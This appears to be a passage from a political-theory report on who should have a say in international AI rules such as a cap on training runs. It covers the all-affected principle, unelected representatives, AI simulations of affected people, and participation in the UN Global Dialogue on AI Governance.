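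Giving everyone in the world a say is less absurd for a training cap than for most rules. Fung and Gray open with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which makes the weather milder in some countries and more violent in others. The Dhaka shopkeeper has about as strong a claim to count as affected as the people who face the more violent weather. People with weaker links to the rule are harder to classify. If the cap lowers demand for chips, it also affects a taxi driver who works outside a chip factory in Taiwan, but few people would give him a say for that reason. Some theorists therefore count only effects on fundamental interests. This would exclude the taxi driver, but the data worker's lost income would remain a hard case.

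The patient's case raises a different doubt, because the cap would take away nothing he has now. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* rejects the idea that only people who stand to lose have a claim to a say. People usually defend the principle on the grounds that everyone should be able to protect their interests and govern themselves, and both reasons apply to someone who stands to gain. That seems right here, because whether the patient loses a medicine or fails to gain one depends on whether we treat ever larger training runs as normal. Companies already choose the size of their runs, so growth without a treaty would also result from a decision.

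Miller's stronger objection is that having a lot at stake may be the wrong reason to take part. Job candidates care a great deal about the result but don't sit on the selection committee, and firms that bid for a government contract don't help to award it. According to Miller, affected people can generally demand that the deciding body give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be able to put their case in a consultation, and in fewer cases still they may have a right to a place in the body itself.

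This fits the engineer fairly well, because her interest in the cap looks like a bidder's, but it fits the patient badly. Due consideration is a good substitute for a seat only if someone has a duty to give it. A selection committee should be impartial, and someone can hold it to that. Treaty negotiators defend their own states, some of which host the companies, and none of them has the job of considering a patient in Bolivia.

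### Who draws up the list?

Even if the thirty governments accept that affected people should have a say, someone must still decide who those people are. If a committee decides, people can ask who chose the committee and whether those it left out had any part in choosing it. Miller writes that a democracy apparently "cannot be democratic all the way down". Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who thought that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes about boundaries.

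The problem looks less hopeless if democracy is an ideal as well as a method of decision, a distinction Arrhenius draws in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. The regress threatens only the method, so a critic who holds the ideal can argue, without first winning a vote, that a list without the patient is worse than a list with him. Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, looks for the right procedure in the all-affected principle itself. By that logic, leaving the patient off the list affects him, so he has a claim to a say in drawing it up.

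Sofia Näsström, who examined the principle in a 2011 article, treats boundaries as continually contested by people with opposing interests. Miller worries that a democracy whose membership is always in dispute can't make coherent decisions over time. In his earlier article *Democracy's Domain* (2009), he gave weight to stable communities whose members trust one another, which often means existing states. That is sensible for schools and pensions, but no such community exists for a training cap, and the patient's complaint is that existing states have left him out. Bohman's answer to a similar circular problem works better here. He argues that people can start from an unjust order if they have enough standing to challenge it. The governments could therefore begin with an imperfect list, provided that the people missing from it could get it reopened.

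### A say in proportion to the stake

Even if nearly everyone is affected, some people are affected far more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, would replace equal power with power in proportion to each person's stake. By a stake they mean how much a decision affects a person's real interests, not how strongly the person feels about it. Equal votes in a national election are then a special case, reasonable because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

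They measure stakes separately for each pair of options. Suppose the medicine needs a run too large for a strict cap but small enough for a loose one. If only the medicine matters, the patient has a large stake in the choice between the strict cap and the loose one, but none in the choice between the loose cap and no cap.

Let I(x) stand for how well off a person would be under option x. Her voting weight in a choice between x and y is the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)), where f is a function that rises more slowly the better off she is. If f is the square root, a data worker who moves from 1 to 4 gets a weight of 1, because the roots are 1 and 2. An engineer who moves from 81 to 100 also gets 1, although her gain is more than six times as large. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, weighted majority voting ranks the options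 by the total of f(I) across all voters. This rules out the cycles that can occur in ordinary majority voting, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The five groups come out in a different order under each principle:

| Group | Subject to the cap? | Affected by it? | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the labs | Yes | Yes | Moderate, as most could find other work |
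| Workers who label data | Only on a broad reading | Yes, if orders fall | Larger than the lost pay suggests, because they are poor |
| Patients | Only on a broad reading | Yes, if a larger run would lead to a medicine | Large if the medicine is likely |
| People exposed to a catastrophe | Only on a broad reading, if outside the thirty states | Yes, nearly everyone | Depends on the chance of catastrophe |
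| Future people | Not yet | Yes | Possibly the largest |

Someone has to supply the numbers, though, and for the cap the outcome depends almost entirely on them. Say the patient has thirty years left. Larger runs would give him a one in ten chance of a medicine worth ten more years, or one year on average. A catastrophe would take all thirty. If the cap removes a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe, it saves him 0.3 years on average, so he is better off without it, with a stake of 0.7 years. If it removes a one in ten chance, it saves him three years, so he should support it, with a stake of two years. At one in thirty the effects cancel, and he gets no weight. Informed people's estimates of the real chance span a wider range than one in a hundred to one in ten.

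Brighouse and Fleurbaey anticipate a related complaint, that nobody would need to vote if stakes were so easy to measure. They answer that weights measure how much people have at stake, while votes show which option they favour. For the cap, a single estimate of risk determines both. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let people vote on their own reasonably informed beliefs, so the patient could still make up his own mind, but someone else would have set his weight. They don't offer the principle as a ready-made method, and it is more useful as a reason to notice when one person has far more at stake than another.

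In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that avoids measuring how much each decision affects each person. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. The patient could put most of his voting power into the decision on the cap. However, a poor person with six urgent problems would have to spread her power more thinly than a rich person with a single cause.

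Unborn people can't vote under any of these schemes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have today's voters act as their trustees, including voters without children, since it would be insulting to assume that childless people don't care about the future. The trustees would have a conflict of interest if larger training runs brought them medicines now but endangered people born later.

### Letting people come forward

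Another reply is that members of an affected public, rather than officials, could do the listing. They would come forward and explain how the cap affects them, and the body would check that the effect was plausible without having to measure it.

The engineers would probably come forward first, because they know what the cap means and have colleagues to organise with. The patient may never learn that a larger model might have helped to cure him. So even if people can identify themselves as affected, someone needs to look for those who haven't come forward. *The All-Affected Principle* describes a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire", in which an unheard interest is a reason to investigate but doesn't settle what the person is owed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which applies its framework to the approval of an AI data centre, lists the "potentially affected publics, whether or not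 represented" separately from the officials, companies, scientists and advocates who decide or advise. It also has researchers record whether each rule gives an agency a duty or gives an affected person a right. Only a right would be much use to a patient the agency had overlooked.

### Erman and Furendal on global AI governance

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, have brought this dispute to AI in a series of papers. People often judge AI governance by its results, so a cap would be good if it lowered the risk of catastrophe. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that this view overlooks how the rules come about. Their comment *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* adds that this view reduces governance to carrying out an agenda already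 set. They write that for AI governance to be democratic, the people affected by AI should decide its goals together.

For the cap, the patient and the shopkeeper would have a say in whether the treaty should aim to prevent catastrophe, spread the benefits of AI or do both, before anyone argued about the limit. This is close to Bohman's view, but their standard requires more, because it gives affected people a direct or indirect say in the decision itself, on equal terms. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would accept equal terms only where stakes are equal.

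Erman and Furendal doubt that companies can be "democratic agents", which decide on behalf of others because voters, or a body that voters chose, gave them the authority. Nobody has authorised OpenAI or Microsoft in this way. At best, such companies can be "agents of democracy", which promote values such as transparency. But states gave the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law, and Erman and Furendal think groups with moral authority might one day get a similar role in AI.

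*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) notes that AI affects everyone, so its development should arguably be under democratic control, and adds that who should have a say depends on why one values democracy. The two principles disagree for this reason. If democracy matters because it protects people's interests, the patient and the shopkeeper belong in the process, but if it matters because people should make the laws that bind them, the engineer comes first. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) calls for structures that let those affected influence regulation, and argues that strong legal frameworks are essential. A binding treaty would at least make some people subject to the cap, which a pledge would not.

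Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, uses less theory to argue for including everyone. She reasons that every citizen is a stakeholder because AI now affects health care, insurance and the media. She also sets out the case for relying on experts, who settle scientific questions with evidence and sometimes have to act faster than the public can deliberate. Specialists should decide how much computing makes a model dangerous, but not how much danger the shopkeeper should accept for the sake of the patient's medicine.

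The two questions are hard to separate in practice. Specialists would have to decide whether the cap covers the computing a developer uses to improve a model after the main training run, and their choice would make the cap stricter or looser. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* found serious shortcomings in transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in how the EU hands such choices to standards bodies under the AI Act.

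### A wider right to start than to decide

Most objections to a broad definition of "affected" are objections to giving more people votes. Billions of new voters would outnumber the existing ones, interested parties could bias a decision, and a constantly changing membership could make decisions incoherent. Letting someone start a deliberation takes away nobody's vote, and no official has to calculate her stake. A treaty body could therefore let anyone the cap might plausibly affect bring it a matter, and leave the decision to a narrower group. Goodin's "possibly affected" standard is too broad for deciding who votes, but it is workable for deciding who may file, which is the first of the five tests.

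The data worker and forty-nine colleagues could then ask the body to discuss what happens to people whose contracts end, without having to show that they had more at stake than the engineer. The shopkeeper could ask for a lower limit. Fung and Gray count the standing to speak, like the vote, as a form of influence, and they quote the philosopher Carol Gould, who would give distant people democratic input "if not fully equal participation rights".

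This solution has drawbacks. A body can discuss only so many matters in a year, so someone would have to choose among the files and would regain some of the power the right was supposed to spread. The right might also appeal to governments because they give up so little by granting it. Lafont's objection to Bohman applies fully to the shopkeeper, whose life may depend on a decision that other people will make. Somebody with that much at stake may well have a claim to a vote too, and nobody should use the right to file as a reason to refuse it.

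Future people can't use even the wider right, because they can't sign a file or say whether they would prefer the medicines or the lower risk. Someone alive today would have to file for them.

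## What entitles someone unelected to speak for affected people?

Unborn people depend on others to speak for them, and in practice so do most living people. A data worker in Nairobi is unlikely to fly to Geneva for a meeting on AI, so if her complaint is raised there, someone else will probably raise it. The other participants can fairly ask who authorized that person to speak for her.

By default, international bodies assume that a government speaks for its people. This is useful because everyone knows whom Kenya's delegates represent, the delegates can make promises that bind Kenya, and Kenyans can vote out a government that makes bad ones.

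The default of letting governments speak for their people plainly fails stateless people and those who cannot remove their rulers, but it can also fail people in a working democracy. Suppose the data workers in Nairobi want higher rates per task. Their government also speaks for the contractors who employ them, and it may fear that higher rates would send the work abroad. Governments in the Philippines and Venezuela could reason the same way. The workers would then lose in each country separately, and no delegation has the job of adding up their losses across countries.

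Elected politicians sometimes speak for people outside their electorate. Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, gives the example of Barney Frank, a Massachusetts congressman who saw himself as representing gay and lesbian Americans everywhere. His district knew about this work and could have voted him out over it. A member of the European Parliament could similarly take up the cause of Kenyan data workers, but only Europeans could vote her out for doing it badly.

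So the Kenyans would lack the authorisation and accountability that an election provides. Authorisation is how people empower a representative beforehand, and accountability is how they question or sanction the representative afterwards. Several political theorists have asked whether people can have these without an election, and they disagree about what would count as either.

### A claim that people can refuse

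In *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, the political theorist Michael Saward (2016) defines a representative claim as a claim "to represent or to know what represents the interests of someone or ...". Presidents, Greenpeace and some pop stars all make such claims. Winning an election is a strong ground for one, but expertise and shared experience can also be grounds.

Saward considers a claim to represent people democratically legitimate if those people accept it in conditions that let them choose openly and without coercion. He deliberately sets no separate standard for what makes a good representative. If data workers reject an expert labour economist and accept a less capable former colleague, the colleague has the better claim. Saward also asks whether rivals can make competing claims, whether the claimant responds to criticism, and whether some groups are so marginal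 that nobody notices them.

On this account, unelected speakers have some advantages. They can focus on one grievance, take up a recent problem, and work across borders. Because they hold no office, they also have to say publicly whom they speak for, so those people have a specific claim to dispute.

It is hard to find out whether people have accepted someone's claim to speak for them. Most data workers will never hear that a group in Brussels says it represents them, so their silence doesn't show whether they accept the claim. Saward admits that judging a claim may take close study of the particular case. He also points out that low support is good evidence where people are free to speak, but high support is much weaker evidence where they are not.

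For people who aren't free, Saward offers a second-best rule of favouring speakers who are working to bring about freer conditions. His examples are Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who campaigned for marginalised groups and was killed for it, and Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the opposition to military rule in Myanmar. Saward's article came out in March 2016, just before her party took office. In 2019 she went to The Hague to defend Myanmar against the charge of genocide against the Rohingya, most of whom are stateless. Someone can sincerely work for freer conditions and still be a poor spokesperson for the people those conditions leave out. The rule therefore better justifies giving someone a temporary hearing than a lasting entitlement to speak.

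Unborn people cannot accept anything, so no one can meet Saward's test in their case. Some theorists have proposed a proxy for them in parliament, but that proxy would be a guardian appointed by living voters.

### Answering to two groups at once

In 2000, after protesters shut down trade talks in Seattle, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", implying that nobody had. Montanaro argues in *Who Elected Oxfam?* that someone becomes a representative when they claim to speak for others and the relevant decision-makers recognise the claim. By this standard, Oxfam represented the world's poor in the World Bank's talks on debt relief, because the Bank brought it in as their representative. The singer Bono said of Africans, "They haven't asked me to represent them," but he lobbied the leaders of the G8 on their behalf.

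Whether this kind of representation is democratic is a separate question. Montanaro (2008) asks whether the speaker responds to people whom existing politics serves badly, and whether those people have any real input into what the speaker does. A speaker who responds to them without giving them input is a trustee, who may achieve a lot but decides alone what they need. A lobby that gives plenty of input to members who are already powerful only offers them another way to be heard. An organisation that fails both tests has failed as a representative. Montanaro's example is the Ku Klux Klan's claim to represent white people.

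Self-appointed speakers answer both to the people they claim to speak for and to the officials, donors and members whose recognition makes the claim effective. These two groups may want different things. A data workers' campaign might need its workers to tell it what to ask for and a foundation to pay its rent. Montanaro sees a risk that the campaign will come to feel increasingly accountable to the foundation.

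Officials are a weak safeguard against this. She notes that the European Commission invites such organisations into its policy-making without requiring them to show that they represent anybody. If a claim to speak for people becomes representation once decision-makers recognise it, a forum can choose the spokesperson it finds easiest to deal with.

Montanaro is more hopeful in the conference abstract *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, which argues that a claim to speak for a group can help create that group, because people may not see that they share a problem until somebody names it. A people can then, on this argument, govern itself partly by accepting or rejecting what others say on its behalf. A woman who grades chatbot answers in Nairobi and a man who labels street scenes in Manila might start to think of themselves as data workers in this way. But the person who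 named the group will also have given the first description of what it wants, and that description is hard to dislodge.

### Stakes, viewpoints and lotteries

Terry Macdonald's *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008) starts from power rather than claims. Macdonald looks for any organisation, public or private, whose power restricts people's control over their own lives seriously enough to need justifying. The people it restricts form a constituency, whatever their nationality. An AI company that sets pay rates for tasks and an agency that capped training runs would each have a constituency, and the same data worker could belong to both.

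On Macdonald's view, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) may represent these constituencies if people have some means, as voters do, of telling the organisation what they want, seeing what it does, and taking away its power if it ignores them. This test is more demanding than Saward's and seems the right one for anybody who will bargain on other people's behalf. It is hard to pass, though, because NGOs depend on donors but rarely on data workers. Macdonald's scheme also needs someone to decide which powers count and whom they restrict, which brings back the dispute over who draws up the list of affected people.

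John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed in 2008 that a body could represent viewpoints instead of people. They call these viewpoints discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue. People who share one discourse about AI might see it mainly as a chance for poor countries to catch up, while others might see it as a danger that no company should be free to create. To find the discourses, researchers can ask a varied group of people to rank a set of statements, then use statistics to group similar rankings. For each group, they would pick someone whose ranking fits it closely, and those people would sit in a Chamber of Discourses.

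Representing discourses suits international rules fairly well because nobody has to define the population first. The speakers stay accountable by arguing in terms that others who share the discourse would recognise. But researchers choose the statements used to identify the discourses, so a concern that none of them thought to include will not appear in the results. A discourse with fifty million adherents may also get the same single seat as one with fifty thousand. That is tolerable if the body only exchanges reasons, but much less so if it votes.

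Saward has a different worry about such schemes. When a state gives unofficial representatives an official role, they can lose the ties to people that made them worth hearing. He cites research by Sarah Maddison on Australia, where a series of elected national bodies for Aboriginal people failed. Governments had created and funded these bodies, which had too little connection to Aboriginal communities. An AI forum that set up its own council of affected people could have the same problem, even with good intentions.

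Hélène Landemore would choose representatives by lottery. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections favour people who are already prominent or confident, whereas a lottery gives everybody an equal chance to serve. She separates whether a selection method is democratic from whether those selected have a right to decide. For them to have that right, she wants a majority to have approved the arrangement at some point, for example in a referendum on the constitution that sets it up.

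No worldwide electorate exists to give that approval. A lottery also needs a list to draw from, and most lists leave out stateless people and informal workers. Cristina Lafont objects that everybody else would have to defer to a few people whose reasoning they hadn't followed. Still, a data worker chosen by lottery can speak honestly about her own work. A well-drawn group of data workers can show what others in their position might think after hearing the evidence, but it cannot make deals for workers who never asked it to.

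### Doing without ballots

An election authorises the winner and holds the previous winner to account on the same day. Without one, people have to authorise representatives and hold them to account bit by bit. Montanaro describes this authorisation as retrospective, because someone first claims to speak for people, who then affirm or ignore the claim over months or years.

| Means | What it mainly provides | Who can use it | Where it breaks down |
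|---|---|---|---|
| Membership vote | Both | Members | The poorest seldom pay dues |
| Open nomination | Authorisation | Anyone who hears of it in time | Well-organised groups supply most of the names |
| Petition | Authorisation for one demand | Anyone who can sign safely | A signature on one demand says nothing about the next |
| Public reporting | Accountability | Anyone who can read the report | Nothing need follow from a bad report |
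| Exit | Accountability | Members and donors | Those outside have nothing to leave |
| Disavowal | Accountability | Anyone spoken for | It needs a place where people will notice it |

Oxfam International lets members elect representatives to its board, as Montanaro records, and members who dislike its direction can leave without waiting for an election. But its members aren't the world's poor. The Rwanda Women's Network, which helps survivors of sexual violence, has no members. The survivors can complain, but they have to rely on the staff to listen.

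Disavowal fits Saward's test best because anyone can use it without joining or paying. Montanaro treats it as a form of exit in which people reject the speaker's claim to represent them, whereas people who complain usually want the speaker to improve. She cites Islamic authorities' condemnation of the World Trade Center attacks as evidence against Osama bin Laden's claim to represent Muslims. Those authorities had pulpits and newspapers, but a data worker who objects to her self-appointed spokesman may have only a phone. The forum he addresses would therefore need to publish her objection next to his claim.

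### How it works in practice

Evidence on unelected representatives comes mostly from local government in Europe. In *How can non-elected representatives secure democratic representation?* (2022), Karin Fossheim studied governance networks, in which officials and outsiders work on a policy together. She compared the views of the unelected representatives, the people they represented, and the decision-makers who listened to them.

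The three groups mostly agreed that democratic representation rested on continuing contact between representatives and the people they spoke for. In their view, authorisation could come from several sources or none, and accountability meant explaining and discussing. Theory had led her to expect that people would need the power to punish a representative, but the groups didn't consider it essential.

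That is good news for any body that can't hold elections, but the result may partly reflect the setting. The research covers Oslo, according to Fossheim's (2022) library record. A resident of Oslo who feels misrepresented can also vote for the city council and call a local newspaper, so she may manage without sanctions, but a worker on a short contract in Nairobi has fewer such options.

An earlier article, *The Responsibility of an Audience* (2021), starts from the argument that many people lack the resources to approve or oppose those who speak for them, so the officials who let such speakers in have a responsibility to check. It draws on interviews, documents and observation from seven Norwegian business and urban development networks. Officials there accepted speakers more for their credibility and qualifications than for their connection to the people represented, and disagreed about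 whether contact with those people mattered to the content of what the speaker said. If speakers at AI forums are chosen the same way, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't be, an articulate policy expert will get a place ahead of a union officer.

*Determining the Democratic Quality of Non-Electoral Representation in Local State–Society Networks* (Fossheim and Vollaard, 2022) uses a larger survey to examine how representatives see themselves, with answers from 3,232 unelected members of local networks in 20 European countries. More than three-quarters agreed that the people they represented supported what they said, and about three-quarters felt obliged to explain themselves. Asked how they kept people informed, 68% chose personal contact, which only works for people who know the representative. Half chose general meetings, and 10% said they didn't inform the people they represented.

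The survey's ratings are the representatives' own opinions of themselves, as the paper acknowledges. On a combined scale from 0 to 8, business representatives rated themselves about a quarter of a point higher than private individuals did, and people from voluntary organisations rated themselves nearly half a point lower. It would be odd to conclude that businesses are the most democratic spokespeople. The survey also found higher ratings in networks that worked openly and had more influence over decisions. The paper suggests that people may put more effort into justifying their position when they feel they have to. A forum can create that pressure by asking representatives to justify theirs.

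*How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* (De Wilde, Vik and colleagues) reports from surveys in several countries that activists such as Greta Thunberg can make citizens feel represented. Feeling represented raised citizens' satisfaction with democracy, particularly among marginalised groups. It is at least a sign of the acceptance that Saward looks for, but it gives citizens no control over what Thunberg says next.

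### When the substitute replaces the public

Bohman wanted affected people to have the power to start deliberation themselves, and he was wary of organisations that do it for them, which he called surrogate publics. He granted that they let more people influence decisions, but thought they didn't close the gap between those who govern and those who are governed. Taking part in international civil society is also demanding. It can require a recognised legal status, for example, which the world's poorest people often don't have.

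Funding further distorts the relationship between an organisation and the people it speaks for, because a poor organisation that depends on a richer one for money becomes accountable to the richer one. Institutions can also capture the groups that monitor them, especially if they help to choose who sits on their consultative bodies. Leggewie's *Transnational movements and the question of democracy* describes a related paradox, that NGOs promote democracy in other people's countries while their own structures remain relatively undemocratic. The risk of dependence on funders is clear in AI, because the companies and the people who grew rich from them are obvious donors to anyone who works on the subject.

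Montanaro could reply that this is why we should call such organisations representatives. If Oxfam is only a charity, its main duties are to its members and donors. Once it claims to speak for the poor, it also owes them something, and they can accuse it of failing them. She could add that elections leave many people out, so refusing to recognise unelected speakers would often mean that nobody is heard on their behalf.

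Her reply is right as far as it goes, but poor people may have an excellent complaint against Oxfam and still be unable to make it change course. Bohman's objection is strongest against a forum that treats its list of approved NGOs as the public and admits no one else. It is much weaker if affected people can also bring matters to the forum themselves, because they can then correct or bypass a spokesperson.

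### A coalition for data workers

A coalition that says it speaks for data workers in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela might ask an AI forum to discuss a minimum rate per task and counselling for workers who screen violent material.

The coalition has three partners. The Kenyan partner is a union whose 1,800 members elect its officers. The Philippine partner is an online group of 9,000 freelancers, run by five volunteers. The Venezuelan partner is a pair of researchers who have interviewed 60 workers. A European foundation pays 85% of the coalition's budget.

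The forum should first ask the coalition exactly whom it claims to speak for. The union can speak for its 1,800 members, but most Kenyan data workers may not belong to it, and some may have left because they disliked it. A precise answer is useful because it narrows the coalition's claim to one that others can check, such as "our members in Nairobi" instead of "data workers".

Then it should ask how these people agreed, and what would have happened to anyone who refused. The Filipino volunteers ran a poll on the minimum rate, and 610 of the 700 people who answered were in favour. That is 87% of those who answered and 7% of the group. Freelancers who fear that a minimum rate would send their work elsewhere may not have bothered to reply, or may not have wanted the volunteers to know. In Venezuela, workers told the researchers that they would lose their accounts if they complained in public.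 Saward's second-best rule applies there. The researchers deserve a hearing for what they have learned, but they don't have a mandate from having done 60 interviews.

The forum should see the foundation's grant agreement to find out whether the foundation can change what the coalition says. A clause that requires an annual audit is harmless, but one that lets the foundation approve the coalition's demands would mean that the coalition speaks partly for the foundation. It would also help to know whether the counselling proposal came from the workers or from the application form.

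The forum should ask what the coalition told workers after its last appearance and whether any of them objected. To check the answer, it could post the coalition's claim for thirty days in Swahili, Tagalog, Spanish and English, and let any data worker dispute it in confidence. A small number of replies wouldn't prove much, but if two hundred Filipino freelancers wrote to reject the minimum rate, the forum should listen to the coalition differently.

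The forum could hear the Kenyan officers as the union's elected representatives, the Filipino volunteers as people reporting a poll, and the Venezuelan researchers as witnesses, instead of giving each group a simple yes or no. It could put the minimum rate on its agenda in response to any one of them, because a discussion based on a mistaken claim wastes only a few hours, and others can correct the claim during it.

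Settling the matter requires far more authority than raising it. Suppose the companies offered to fund counselling if the coalition dropped the minimum rate. The union could put the offer to a vote of its members, but nobody in the coalition could accept it for the Venezuelans, even if the researchers thought it was best for them. Macdonald's stricter test should apply when a speaker can make concessions on other people's behalf.

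These questions could easily become an excuse to exclude people. Government delegates never have to answer them, even if nobody elected their governments. A forum that examined a Nairobi union for weeks but automatically admitted an autocrat's envoy would hold the weaker party to a higher standard. Forums should keep the questions short, help small groups answer them, and let people speak on their own behalf without asking about mandates.

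### Simulating the people who aren't there

Researchers can use AI models to simulate affected people's views without a spokesperson. They describe a person to the model, such as a 34-year-old woman in Nairobi who labels data, ask it to answer as she would, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. This costs almost nothing and takes an afternoon, so forums that can't afford a survey in forty languages will be tempted to do this instead.

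In one of the best-known tests, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a model, and had it answer questions from a long-running US social survey as that person would. The model matched the person's real answers 69% of the time. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. When it had only demographic details such as age, race and gender, it did 71% as well.

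The simulation worked best for people whom someone had already found and talked to for two hours, and that person could also have asked them about the rule.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with survey data from dozens of countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found the same year that telling a model to take a country's perspective moved its answers closer to the opinions of people there, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes.

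Those models are old now, and current ones may do considerably better, but checking them is the harder problem. Researchers can measure a simulation's accuracy only where they have real answers to compare it with. Good surveys are scarcest among stateless people, informal workers and others whom a forum would most want to simulate, and there are none of people not yet born.

Even if the simulation were accurate, that wouldn't give it the authority to speak for Filipino freelancers, just as predicting an election to within a point doesn't entitle a pollster to take office. It might still predict their views on a minimum rate better than the coalition does. If it predicted that most of them oppose the rate, a forum would be foolish to ignore that and should ask the freelancers themselves.

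On Saward's test, the workers have to be able to accept or refuse a claim to speak for them, and a simulated worker's acceptance does not commit any real worker. Bohman's objection goes further. Someone else picks every question the simulated worker answers, so she is only consulted and will never raise a subject the forum had not thought of. The operator also picks the model and writes the description of her. If an AI company did this with its own model, the real workers might never learn that anyone had spoken in their name and would have no chance to disavow it.

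## What can affected people start at today's AI bodies?

Suppose a data worker in Nairobi, acting without a coalition, wants international AI rules to cover the pay and working conditions of people who grade models' answers. She has no seat on the bodies that write these rules, so her chances depend on what each one lets outsiders do. The UN is the natural place to begin, because its Global Dialogue on AI Governance invited written submissions from the public and left a fairly full record of what followed.

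### Who chose the Dialogue's subjects

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out yearly sessions of up to two days, covering seven areas: safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries that lack skills and computing power, AI's wider effects on society, compatibility between national approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software, data and models. Military AI is outside the mandate, so someone who wants governments to discuss autonomous weapons has to raise them in another forum.

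For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs to identify the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The 2026 co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, circulated a draft on 1 April that grouped the seven areas into four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights. They wrote in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (2026) that they had drawn on consultations with governments, UN agencies and others. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the grouping was based on feedback from member states and does not reopen the seven areas.

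Consultations began in January, and written submissions were due by 30 April. Someone who wrote in February may have had some influence on the four themes, but anyone who wrote in mid-April was commenting on a structure that already existed. The final programme kept all four themes from the draft, though the co-chairs reworded two of the subtitles, bringing both closer to the language governments had agreed in the resolution.

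The questionnaire had similar limits. The Centre for Communication Governance (2026), a research centre in Delhi, reproduced part of it in its submission. One question asked people to tick up to four of the resolution's seven areas and explain their choice in up to 300 words. Another asked what would make the Dialogue a success, which left some room for new ideas.

The data worker's complaint would have fitted under AI's effects on society, since the areas are broad enough to cover almost any civilian subject. But the co-chairs were not obliged to put it to anyone. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, participants at a follow-up meeting in Geneva named labour as one of the subjects missing from it, according to the *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups. Work did come up at the official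 side events, but mostly in terms of retraining people and limiting job losses.

### Writing in and getting in

Anyone could send a written submission. The UN received 1,532 and put them online. On the first of the five tests, who may bring a matter, this is about as open as a global body has been on AI. A data worker with a phone and some English could have written in without asking her government, her employer or a union.

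Attending was much harder. The United Nations required everyone from an NGO, university or company to upload a signed nomination letter on official letterhead, and the organisers reviewed each request. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* confirms that nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity. The data worker could have gone to Geneva only if a union or some other group had nominated her.

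Every participant also had to upload a valid passport or national identity document. This is an ordinary security rule, but stateless people are the most likely to fail it. Some hold a travel document from the state where they live, and many have no papers at all. The rule would have kept many of them from speaking at the meeting, and no delegation represents them. They could still watch the UN's online stream.

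Inside the hall, governments had their own segments. In the April draft, these took up two and a half hours of the first day, and other participants could "follow" them. A government and a non-government participant co-chaired each thematic discussion, and people who had signed up in advance could speak.

The co-chairs also chose eight people to lead the thematic discussions. In a June letter, they reported 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations (United Nations, 2026). Ministers from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica and Spain each shared a theme with someone from outside government: a founder of the AI company Yellow.ai, the head of the Swiss-based DiploFoundation, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, and Linda Bonyo, who founded Lawyers Hub Africa. The group is more varied than the one Finlay criticised at Évian. But the UN had asked for senior candidates,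 so a data worker would not have qualified.

By the UN's count, the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July brought together over 1,000 organisations and more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries. Tammsaar spoke on 8 July of 2,200 participants and 1,800 organisations, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Some of these figures may include people who registered but did not attend. Most UN members sent someone.

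### What governments wanted and what others wanted

The submissions let the UN compare governments' priorities with those of other groups. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technology. Most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means help with skills, computing power and institutions, so that a country can develop and regulate AI for itself.

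This difference matters because governments speak for their people by default, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents chose to take part, and the groups outside government were companies, universities, technical bodies and campaigners, not the general public. Nobody polled Kenyans about their priorities. Each respondent could also tick up to four areas, so a government that put capacity-building first may well have ticked safety too. And a minister whose country has no institute for testing AI could reasonably say that it needs one before it can make anything safe.

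Still, governments have their own reasons for wanting help to build AI capacity. Much of that help would go to ministries, universities and local firms. A government that hopes to attract a data centre also has a motive to play down the centre's effect on nearby wells.

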